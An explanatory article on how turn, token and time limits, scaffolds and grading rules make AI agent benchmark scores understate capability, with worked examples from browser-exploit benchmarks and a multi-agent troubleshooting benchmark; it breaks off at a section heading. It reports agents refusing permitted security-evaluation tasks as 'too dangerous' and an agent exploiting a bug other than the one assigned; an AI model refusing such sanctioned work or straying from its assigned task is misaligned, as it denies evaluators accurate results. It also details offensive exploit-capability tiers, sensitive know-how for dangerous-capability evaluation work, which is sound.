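# How turn limits, grading rules and scaffolds make AI agents look weaker than they are

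## How an agent benchmark turns a model's work into a score

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for agents and a way to check the results. The tasks may be fixing bugs in a program, booking flights in a mock database or completing security exercises on a practice server. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and government testers use the scores to judge what harm people could do with a new model.

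A benchmark score is usually published under the model's name alone, although it depends on both the model and the software around it. That software sets limits, supplies tools and grades the result, and any of these can cause a recorded failure on a task the model could have finished. OpenAI, for example, blamed a 300-turn limit for the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on an exploit-writing benchmark (a turn is roughly one response from the model).

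### One run, from prompt to verdict

In an invented example task, an agent has to repair a small program that reads a file of shop orders and prints their total, but drops the last order whenever the file does not end with a line break. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with a copy of the program inside, where it can run commands and call a "submit" tool to declare that it has finished. The benchmark then runs twelve hidden tests on the program, and the attempt succeeds only if all twelve pass. Each attempt may use at most 40 turns, 30 minutes and 2 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

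The run opens with a system message, which describes the agent's role and tools, and a user message, which contains the task. The model replies with a message that may contain reasoning, commentary and a tool call, here a command to list the files. The software executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this design, called ReAct, and describes the sequence in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. If the model replies without a tool call, AISI's software inserts a nudge, an automatic message telling it to continue. In the order task, the agent might open the program on its second turn, reproduce the fault on its third, spend six turns on the repair and submit on its tenth. The complete record of the run is called the transcript.

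AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for its evaluation software Inspect, defines a turn as one model generation. The tool output that follows appears in the log as a separate message but doesn't count as another turn. Other software counts turns differently. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three coding agents and noted that each one's software has its own definition of a turn and may make a different number of model calls within it. Two of the agents were capped at 40 turns, which may not have allowed them the same number of model calls, and the third had no turn setting, only a 900-second time limit.

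The context, the text the model receives before each response, grows with every turn because the software resends the earlier conversation. Suppose the opening messages take up 2,000 tokens and every turn adds 1,500. The model then receives 2,000 + 1,500(n − 1) tokens on turn n, and a run of n turns uses 2,000n + 750n(n − 1) input tokens in total. By turn 40 the context is 60,500 tokens long, but the run has used 1.25 million. Total use rises roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a limit of 500,000 tokens would have stopped the same run at about turn 25. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but a tester can have it count only the ones the model generates, which would make the same limit last far longer. The context is also limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

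A run's budget is the most it may use, in turns, tokens, time or money. Budgets vary widely across evaluations. *A²E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, allows 30 turns on the τ-bench family of simulated customer-service tasks and eight turns on two other benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it keeps the benchmark's own time limits, which range from ten minutes to three hours and twenty minutes per task.

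The scaffold is the software that prompts the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context. The harness is everything around the model: the scaffold, the limits, the execution environment and the grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Others use these terms more loosely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for instance, separates an "evaluation harness", which runs and grades the tasks, from an "agent harness", its other name for the scaffold. The broad sense of "harness" is more useful for asking why a run failed, because a fault in any of these parts can produce the same score of zero.

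### How runs end

Suppose the same model tries the order task ten times. Models vary from run to run, so testers commonly repeat each task.

| How the run ended | Runs | State of the work | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | All twelve tests pass | 1 |
| Agent submitted a faulty repair | 1 | Two tests fail | 0 |
| Agent stopped early | 1 | It asked for more information and ignored the nudges | 0 |
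| Context full | 1 | It had printed a huge order file into the conversation | 0 |
| Turn limit reached | 2 | It had found the fault and begun the edit | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | It took the request for a security breach and declined | 0 |
| Crash | 1 | The container died on turn 6 | None, or 0 |

Six runs in the table are certain to score zero, but the agent finished the job and got it wrong in only one of them. The score is the same whether the two runs that hit the turn limit needed three more turns or would have made no progress in another three hundred. Inspect grades whatever exists when a limit ends a run, so an agent that had repaired the file but not submitted could still pass if the grader looks only at the file. But according to AISI's manual, runs that reach a limit are nearly always graded incorrect.

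Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer, an unreadable format, an empty answer and a refusal all count as 0, but a run that crashed or got no usable verdict from a grading model is left out of the calculation. AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that lets testers grade a crashed run on whatever it had produced. For the order task, the pass rate (the share of scored runs that succeed) is 3 out of 9 (33%) if the crashed run is left out and 3 out of 10 (30%) if it is graded. Inspect can also label a missing answer differently from a wrong one, but by default it turns both into 0 when it averages repeated runs, so only the individual records show why runs failed.

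An average score can hide why a model failed, as AISI found when it examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver looks for a hidden string. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of an apology for being unable to comply, typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. The pass rate counted those runs as failed attempts. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

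Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per run and no limit on actions or clock time. Scores were unexpectedly low, and when they read low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The budget had not ended those runs, so its generous size did not prevent the low scores.

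The ten runs of the order task can give different scores, depending on the measure. AISI reports pass@k, the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With k = 10, the order task counts as fully solved, although its pass rate is about 30%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 97% for p = 0.3 and k = 10. A user who can run the model ten times and tell which attempt worked is therefore almost certain to get a correct result, even though most attempts fail.

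### Three causes of a low score

The general relation is

score = f(model, harness, task set).

*MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of agents on medical tasks, formally defines a harness h as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, another executes its actions and updates the state of the run, and the last ends the run. The agent is the pair (m, h) of model and harness. Running that pair on a task x produces a transcript τ, and the task's grading function assigns it a value R_x(τ) between 0 and 1. The benchmark score is the average of R_x(τ) over tasks and repeated runs, so every term in it depends on the harness as well as the model. *MedicalHarness* treats the grader as part of the task, while the wide definition above treats it as part of the harness, but the score is calculated the same way.

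A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the harness ended, hampered or misjudged runs that would have succeeded, or that the tasks are defective. In Anthropic's experience, when a current model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most often broken. Its example, from an audit of Terminal-Bench, is a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. This is an engineering team's rule of thumb, not a measured rate, and it fits ordinary software tasks better than tasks chosen to be at the limit of what any model can do.

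Changing the harness can substantially change a score even when the model stays the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models on the standard scaffold. The paper concludes that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for at least as much variation as the choice of model. One model tested with two scaffolds, one of them from the model's own developer, is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that a gap of a few points between two models means little when their harnesses differ.

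The scaffold's effect on a score depends on the model, so a tester has to measure it for each model and can't apply a standard correction. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

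### What a fixed budget buys, and what a model can do

Whether a limit distorts a score depends on what the score is for. A software company that will pay two dollars per bug wants to know how many bugs an agent can fix at that price. This is a fixed-cost question, and the limit is part of it, so a run that would have succeeded at five dollars counts as a failure. A tester may instead want to know the model's maximum capability, meaning what a determined user could get from it with money, patience and some skill at setting it up. Measuring that takes elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do through better prompts and tools, larger budgets and repeated attempts.

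A limit is binding when it ends runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The resulting loss is a harness artefact (a part of the score that comes from the test set-up and not from the ability under test) only if someone offers the score as an answer to the maximum-capability question. Limits also have a legitimate purpose, because agents do get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and commands can hang forever. Some limits barely lower the score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from a typical 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by 0.3 points.

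A turn limit is not well suited even to measuring what an agent can do at a fixed cost, because two models held to 40 turns may run up very different bills. In the order task, the fortieth turn sends the model thirty times as much text as the first, and an agent that reads large files will use even more. A company that cares about cost would do better to limit it directly, which Inspect allows.

Measuring an agent's maximum capability requires its own test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run and, in one version of the experiment, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. The relevant figure depends on what the user needs. A user who wants working code can check each attempt by running it, so the higher figure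 is relevant. But if a user asks a question nobody has answered, no one can mark the attempts, so the higher figure is too generous.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at both large and small budgets matter for misuse. Results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, and results at small budgets indicate what people with few resources could achieve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that when the price per token falls, people with ordinary means can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive. An estimate of what a model can do for a fixed cost can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

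A success shows that an ability exists, provided the agent did not cheat, but a failure shows only that this model did not succeed in this harness. In safety work, it is easy to mistake such a failure for a lack of ability. Testers look for dangerous abilities partly to establish that a model lacks them, and developers and governments may relax safeguards because of that finding. An understated score then does more harm than it would in a product comparison, where the main loss is a sale. For example, AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 2.5 million, the budget AISI had earlier used for its shorter cyber tasks, would have recorded no completions, even for the models that finished the exercise with larger budgets.

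## The 300-turn limit and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent browser vulnerabilities

OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% score on 3 September 2026, when it announced its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI blamed the score on a 300-turn limit, which comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark whose designers had considered and rejected other kinds of limit.

### How ExploitBench grades a run

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. For each bug, the agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, which was already public, and has to show how much an attacker could have done with the bug. Many earlier benchmarks recorded only whether the agent crashed the program. ExploitBench records 16 separate results, called flags, in five tiers.

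| Tier | What the agent has to show | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the code that the fix changed | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering | The vulnerable version misbehaves where the fixed one does not | 3 | 37 | 27 |
| Engine control | It controls some memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| General control | It gets at memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 |
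| Takeover | It redirects the program, up to running code of its own choosing | 2 | 18 | 1 |

The last two columns show the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag in the tier. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not generally available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only one of eight public models to get past the sandbox in this set-up.

A program checks every flag, with no person or language model as judge. For the higher tiers, it sets challenges with random values and repeats them in three rounds, and the agent must pass all three to earn the flag. An agent can submit any number of attempts during a run, and it keeps any flag it has earned. The run ends early if the agent earns the top flag, which requires arbitrary code execution (running its own code).

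Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run, and got credit for any flag it earned in at least one run. Lee and Brumley used the same plain scaffold for all nine models in their main results. They also repeated the test with automatic coaching messages, and tested GPT-5.5 a third time in Codex, OpenAI's own command-line agent. The experiment had 2,337 runs in total.

### Why ExploitBench counts turns

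Lee and Brumley argue that a limit on money would penalise models whose providers charge more per token, and prices varied widely among the nine models. An average run cost $0.77 with MiniMax M2.7 and $204 with Mythos Preview. On one bug, Mythos Preview ran its own code in all three attempts, but the cheapest attempt cost about $43, so all three would have failed under a $40 cap.

They object to a time limit because it would penalise a model whose provider responded slowly that day. They cite ExploitGym, a larger exploit benchmark, where the number of turns models completed in the same two hours varied about eightfold. They define a turn as one round of thinking plus one tool call, and describe it as the same unit of effort for every model.

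That description is doubtful. The paper reports that the number of tokens a model writes per turn varied roughly threefold, so one model could write about three times as much as another before reaching turn 300. The instructions also urge agents to send several tool calls in one response when the calls don't depend on each other. If the software counts such a response as one turn, a model that follows this advice can do more within the limit than one that runs a single command at a time.

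Lee and Brumley defend the turn as a unit by reporting that the number of turns models needed to reach the same tier differed by a factor of about two, while their clock times differed more than tenfold. This fits the engine-control tier, which five of the models reached after an average of 139 to 192 turns. It fits the coverage tier less well, which Claude Haiku 4.5 reached after an average of 32 turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 144.

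The paper also considers whether 300 turns was too few. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs within the limit, so the tasks were possible. If the limit had stopped the other eight models, many of their runs would have ended at turn 300. Instead, they stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, which is good evidence that the limit did not hold them back.

A score under the 300-turn limit is much less informative about a model that keeps making progress. In the runs where Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox, it took an average of 206 turns, with a standard deviation of 67. A run only 1.4 standard deviations slower than average would have hit the limit first. The average also leaves out any run that hit the limit before the model got outside the sandbox, so the model may typically need more than 206 turns. Lee and Brumley don't report how many of Mythos Preview's unsuccessful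 runs used all 300 turns.

They also argue that each tier takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, which they see as a sign that reasoning, not the turn budget, is the obstacle. But the milestones they give for Mythos Preview's successful runs rise more slowly, from about 40 turns to 60 and then to between 110 and 200. Even a steep rise in turns would be a reason to expect a turn limit to matter near the top tiers.

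### The correction from 5.5% to 11.5%

OpenAI built its own version of the benchmark because models may have seen the public bugs, or exploits for them, during training. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)". It contains 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities from 13 Chrome releases. The score is the rate at which agents achieve arbitrary code execution, and lower flags don't count. In the results table, Astra scores 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5%.

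A footnote calls the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit in the benchmark". It says that customers using the model's "max" setting would not face such a limit, and that at "similar settings" Sol scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits".

The correction changes Astra's lead as follows:

| | Sol at 5.5% | Sol at 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's score divided by Sol's | 39.0 / 5.5 = 7.1 | 39.0 / 11.5 = 3.4 |
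| Astra's score minus Sol's | 33.5 points | 27.5 points |

Correcting Sol's score cuts the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's by more than half, but it cuts the difference in points by less than a fifth. Astra is still clearly ahead, with more than three times Sol's corrected score. However, the claim that Astra is seven times as successful as its predecessor no longer holds.

On 20 bugs, the three scores equal 1.1, 2.3 and 7.8 successes, so OpenAI must have averaged over repeated runs. If every bug got the same number of runs, a score of 5.5% requires at least ten runs per bug. With ten, Sol would have succeeded in 11 of 200 runs under the original limit and 23 of 200 under the looser one, and Astra in 78 of 200. The looser limit would then have added 12 successes, which is too few to measure the limit's effect precisely.

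The 5.5% score correctly measures what Sol can do in 300 turns and is too low only as an estimate of its maximum capability. If the limits were the only thing that changed, they lowered the score by at least six points.

There is some reason to believe the footnote, because it makes Astra's improvement look smaller and OpenAI had no commercial reason to want that at Astra's launch. However, OpenAI left 5.5% in the results table, so anyone who copies the two scores without reading the footnote will report the sevenfold lead.

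### What OpenAI left out

The announcement does not give the number of runs per bug or the share of runs that the turn limit ended (the cut-off rate). Without the cut-off rate, readers can't tell how much Sol's score might have risen with no limit. If the 300-turn limit ended 10% of Sol's runs, lifting it could have raised the score to 15.5% at most. If it ended 60% of them, the score could have reached 65.5% at most.

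OpenAI also does not give the new limit. "Hitting fewer limits" implies that some runs still ended at one, so even 11.5% may understate what Sol can do. The announcement does not explain "similar settings" either. If OpenAI changed anything else between the two tests, such as how much the model reasons before each action, the six points are not purely an effect of the limit.

The announcement also doesn't state whether Astra ran into the 300-turn limit. If it did, its 39.0% score is too low as well, and comparing it with Sol's corrected score understates Astra's lead.

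OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer safety document published with the model, does not answer these questions in its text on the evaluation. It says that Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol, which may mean that Astra also needed fewer turns. But an agent that issues many short commands can use many turns and few tokens. The system card also warns that OpenAI's capability tests in general give a lower bound on capability, and that longer runs could reveal behaviour that the tests did not.

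An appendix that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September gives Astra 31.5% on the June–August bugs, down from 39.0% in the announcement, and does not explain the difference. That 7.5-point gap is larger than the six-point correction to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With Astra at 31.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.5%, Astra's lead shrinks again, to 20 points, or a ratio of 2.7. The appendix also reports 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a newer and cheaper model that is easy to confuse with GPT-5.6 Sol, again without stating a turn limit.

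Some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution under the test conditions, as OpenAI acknowledges. Removing those bugs would raise both models' scores by the same factor. If there were five, Astra's 39.0% would become 52.0% and Sol's 11.5% would become 15.3%. The ratio would stay at 3.4, but the difference would grow from 27.5 points to 36.7. The ratio is therefore the safer measure when some tasks may be impossible, though it also changed most when Sol's score changed.

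The announcement also mentions that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the evaluation. Each task was to exploit a specified bug, and OpenAI does not say how it scored runs in which Astra used a different one.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because OpenAI's June–August set is internal, and neither the announcement nor the system card mentions an outside check of the results. For the original benchmark, Lee and Brumley published the transcripts of the public models, so anyone can count the runs that reached turn 300. Anthropic ran its own Claude models on that benchmark, then gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

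### The scores on the original 41 bugs

On the original ExploitBench bugs, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages use a different measure, which OpenAI calls "Cap Percent". The model attempts each bug five times. A bug scores 1 if the model runs its own code in any attempt. Otherwise, the score is the number of different flags the model earned across the five attempts, divided by 16. Cap Percent is the average score over the 41 bugs.

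Partial credit can make a large difference to a score. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of the 16 flags, or 34%, but reached the top tier on only two of the 41 bugs, or 5%. Astra's 100% means that it ran its own code on every bug at least once. Sol, however, could have scored 78.5% by running its own code on as many as 32 bugs, or on none if it averaged between twelve and thirteen flags per bug.

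Taking the best of five attempts raises scores further. A model that succeeds in 11.5% of its runs on every bug would succeed at least once in five attempts on 46% of the bugs, and a model with a 39% success rate would do so on 92%. The ratio between their scores would shrink from 3.4 to 2.0 without any change in ability. Real success rates differ from bug to bug, which makes the increase smaller.

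OpenAI also believes that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it had been given, then recalled a different known bug and exploited that one. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the old set can no longer measure its lead over Sol.

Neither the announcement nor the text of the system card states a turn limit for the scores on the 41 bugs. Lee and Brumley's procedure sets 300 turns, but OpenAI used its own infrastructure and five attempts instead of three. OpenAI may not have applied the limit, or the limit may have lowered Sol's 78.5% as well. Sol's drop from 78.5% to 5.5% can't be attributed to the turn limit or to unfamiliar bugs alone, because the scoring rule also changed.

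Sol's 78.5% score helps explain why the turn limit could matter for Sol even though it apparently did little harm to earlier models. The three lower tiers contain nine of the 16 flags, so a model that never gets past them on a bug scores at most 56% on it. To average 78.5%, Sol must have earned flags in the top two tiers on at least 21 of the 41 bugs. In Lee and Brumley's main results, GPT-5.5 did this on two bugs and the other seven public models on none. Their evidence that turns were not the obstacle therefore comes from models that rarely reached the stage where runs get long.

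### Astra's lead on other tests

Because of the missing details, the June–August scores alone don't show even roughly how large Astra's lead is. But OpenAI has also compared the two models on other exploit tests, and Irregular, an outside security firm, tested both on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware.

| Test | What counts | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
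| ExploitBench, 41 known bugs | Partial credit, best of five attempts | 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 | None |
| June–August bugs, as printed | Code execution | 39.0% | 5.5% | 7.1 | 300 turns, for Sol |
| June–August bugs, corrected | Code execution | 39.0% | 11.5% | 3.4 | Not given |
| ExploitGym | Code execution through the intended bug | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 | A token limit of unstated size |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 38.1% | 15.0% | 2.5 | Not given |

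Astra scores higher in every comparison, but the printed June–August score gives by far the largest ratio in the table. The corrected score, 11.5%, gives a ratio closer to the others. That doesn't prove the correction is right, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count.

A result from outside OpenAI also supports ranking GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 of its full attempts at an AISI exercise, while Sol did not succeed. A technical error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence of their ranking than of how either would do against a real network.

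These ratios don't measure how much better Astra is at finding and exploiting bugs in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that when Brumley presented the first ExploitBench results, he warned that they might not carry over to other targets, such as web applications. The same caution applies to the results on OpenAI's 20 bugs, which are also all in V8.

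On ExploitGym, by contrast, OpenAI removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for both models before scoring them. It says in another footnote that this had little impact because both models work fast enough. Sol apparently achieved most of its ExploitGym successes within six hours, but it could still have succeeded on more of the June–August bugs after turn 300.

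## How limits on turns, tokens and time cut runs short

When a limit ends a run, the tester learns that the agent needed more than the limit allowed, but not whether it would ever have finished. Similarly, when a five-year medical study ends, researchers know that the surviving patients lived at least five years, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such observations censored, and treating cut-off runs as censored gives a simple formula for a limit's effect on a score.

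### How the score depends on the limit

Let T be the effort a run needs to succeed, in whatever unit the limit uses, with T infinite for a run that would never succeed. The expected score at a budget of B is then

S(B) = P(T ≤ B),

or the probability that a run succeeds before its budget runs out. As B grows, S(B) rises until it reaches the share of runs that would succeed with no limit at all.

Suppose that a share s of all runs succeeded and a share c were cut off by the limit before succeeding. The other runs failed for reasons that a higher limit would not change, such as submitting a wrong answer. Without the limit, the score would be between s, if none of the cut-off runs would have succeeded, and s + c, if all of them would have. In the earlier example of the order task, three of ten runs succeeded and two reached the turn limit, so the pass rate without that limit would be between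 30% and 50%.

These bounds hold only if the agent would behave the same under a different limit. An agent that knows it has 20 turns may skip checks it would make with 40. The bounds can also fail if the agent undoes its own success, for example by continuing to edit a repair that already worked. Because s and c come from a limited number of runs, a repeat of the test can also land outside the bounds by chance.

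A tester who records when each run succeeded can work out the score for any lower limit without running the agent again. For example, the share of runs that succeeded by turn 100 is the score the agent would have received under a 100-turn limit, as long as it did not know the limit. Higher limits need new runs, because the results don't show what would have happened after the cutoff.

### How a limit can reverse a ranking

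Suppose that two invented models follow the curve

S(B) = p(1 − e^(−B/m)),

where p is the share of runs that would succeed with no limit and m is the average number of turns those runs need. The older model has p = 0.30 and m = 150. The newer model would succeed twice as often, with p = 0.60, but takes longer, with m = 600.

| Turn limit | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6% | 9.2% |
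| 300 | 25.9% | 23.6% |
| 600 | 29.5% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 30.0% | 57.9% |

The two models score about the same at 366 turns, and at 2,000 turns the newer model scores nearly twice as high as the older one. A tester who used only the 300-turn limit would conclude that the newer model was slightly worse.

The length of the successful runs would hide the problem from the tester by making the 300-turn limit look generous. Under that limit, the newer model's successes take an average of 138 turns instead of 600, because the average leaves out every run that reached the limit.

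The cut-off rates are a better warning. If runs that can't succeed stop on their own before turn 300, the limit ends 4% of the older model's runs and 36% of the newer model's. The bounds are then 25.9% to 30.0% for the older model and 23.6% to 60.0% for the newer one, so either model could rank higher. But if those runs continue until the limit stops them, both cut-off rates are about 75% and the bounds are too wide to be useful.

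### Doubling the step limit in CLASHarness

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal on a real benchmark. It tested models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false or outdated information. For example, another agent might report that a software update is working while a dashboard shows that it is failing. The model has to find out which is true and fix the problem, and it succeeds only if it passes every required check.

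The standard limit is 20 steps, where a step is roughly one tool call. The reference solutions average 10.3 steps, but the software that produced them already had the correct answer. A model that has to look for the answer may need more steps. Lai and colleagues repeated the test on six models with limits of 30 and 40.

| Model | Pass rate, 20 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | Runs ended by the 20-step limit | Runs ended by the 40-step limit |
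|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

The two Claude models rarely reached 20 steps and gained little from a higher limit. The Gemini models often reached 20 steps and gained between 6.5 and 16.3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was cut off most often but did not gain the most. The 20-step limit ended 89.2% of its runs, and doubling the limit added only 10 points. Lai and colleagues found that the model spent its extra steps rereading files and repeating commands. The cut-off rate gives the maximum amount by which a limit could have lowered a model's score, but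 measuring the actual loss requires a rerun with a higher limit.

Claude Opus 5 scored 27.0% when its limit was raised to 40 steps, above its upper bound of 25.7% (its original pass rate of 25.2% plus its cut-off rate of 0.5%). Chance may explain this, because each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, as large as the gain. The agent is also told its limit in this benchmark, so Claude Opus 5 may have worked differently with more steps, perhaps by checking more before it finished.

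Gemini 3.7 Flash led its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 7.5 points at 20 steps and 7.0 points at 30, but at 40 steps the newer model was 2.0 points ahead. At 40 steps, the newer model solved 40 tasks that the older model failed, and failed 28 that the older model solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the newer model's lead is inconclusive.

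Lai and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 60 steps. It scored 30.7%, and the limit ended only 3.3% of its runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 27.2% with 40 steps, and chance would produce a 3.5-point difference only about 1% of the time. The different limits can't explain the whole difference, because more steps could have raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by at most 2.5 points, to 29.7%.

The older model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, apparently graded its own run at 20 steps, so its lead there may be slightly overstated. In an earlier run with a different grader, it scored 18.7%, still well above Gemini 3.8 Flash's 12.8%.

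Gemini 3.8 Flash's results also show that scores beyond the limit are hard to predict. The curve from the invented example, fitted to the model's scores at 20 and 30 steps, predicts about 25% at 40 steps and 37% at 60. The measured scores were 29.2% and 30.7%, so the prediction was too low at 40 steps and too high at 60. The curve assumes that a solvable run is equally likely to finish on each new turn. But in CLASHarness, a model has to investigate before it can fix anything, so few successes come early and many come close together.

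The main CLASHarness ranking compares models run with different step limits. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 28.7% to 25.2%, but Astra had 40 steps and Claude Opus 5 had 20. When both have 40, the lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than either. Astra averaged 26 calls per task, so a 20-step limit would probably have cut many of its runs short.

A limit can also hide the benefit of a setting such as reasoning effort. With 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 20.5% at low effort and 20.3% at high effort, but the limit ended 3.0% of the low-effort runs and 40.7% of the high-effort ones. With 40 steps, the high-effort score rose to 27.2%. Low effort could have reached at most 23.5%, even if every run the limit ended had succeeded.

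A tight limit doesn't always save money either. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's cost per solved task from $4.44 to $3.50, since fewer runs used up their budget and then failed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had less to gain from the higher limit, and its cost per solved task rose from $2.51 to $2.80.

### What each kind of limit penalises

Lee and Brumley objected that time limits penalise slow providers and money limits penalise high prices. Turn limits also penalise agents that work in many small steps, and token limits penalise models that reason at length. The type of limit can therefore determine which of two models gets to do more work.

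Results from a benchmark with a time limit show how much it matters whether a limit is set in turns, tokens or time. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. It must use the bug to run code without authorisation, and it proves this by retrieving a secret value. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the standard defences switched off.

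GPT-5.5 made an average of 375 model calls in 70 minutes per task, at a cost of about $35. GLM-5.1, a much cheaper model, made 246 calls in 118 minutes for about $6. At those rates, the models could make the following numbers of calls under three different limits:

| Limit | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 645 | 250 |
| $10 | 109 | 384 |
| 300 calls | 300 | 300 |

The time limit allows GPT-5.5 2.6 times as many calls as GLM-5.1, while the money limit allows it less than a third as many. These figures are rough, because a call costs more as the context grows.

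The effect of a token limit depends on which tokens count. In CLASHarness, the average number of reasoning tokens per step ranged from 50 to 448 across ten models. If only reasoning tokens counted, the most concise model could take about nine times as many steps as the most verbose on the same budget. But Claude Opus 5 received about 845,000 tokens per task and generated about 6,000, so its reasoning would use very little of a budget that counted all tokens. A limit on all tokens would mainly penalise agents that take many steps or read long files.

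Lee and Brumley cited a roughly eightfold spread in turns from ExploitGym, which matches the ratio of GPT-5.4's average of 444 calls to Claude Opus 4.7's 54. But Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per task because it often decided that a bug was not exploitable and stopped. Its calls took about 16 seconds each, close to GPT-5.4's 14 seconds.

Time per call is a better measure of how much a time limit favours some models over others. It ranged from 11 seconds for GPT-5.5 to 29 seconds for GLM-5.1, and part of that was time spent running commands, which doesn't depend on the provider's speed. Lee and Brumley are right that a time limit favours fast models, but the eightfold figure greatly exaggerates the effect.

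### ExploitGym with two hours and with six

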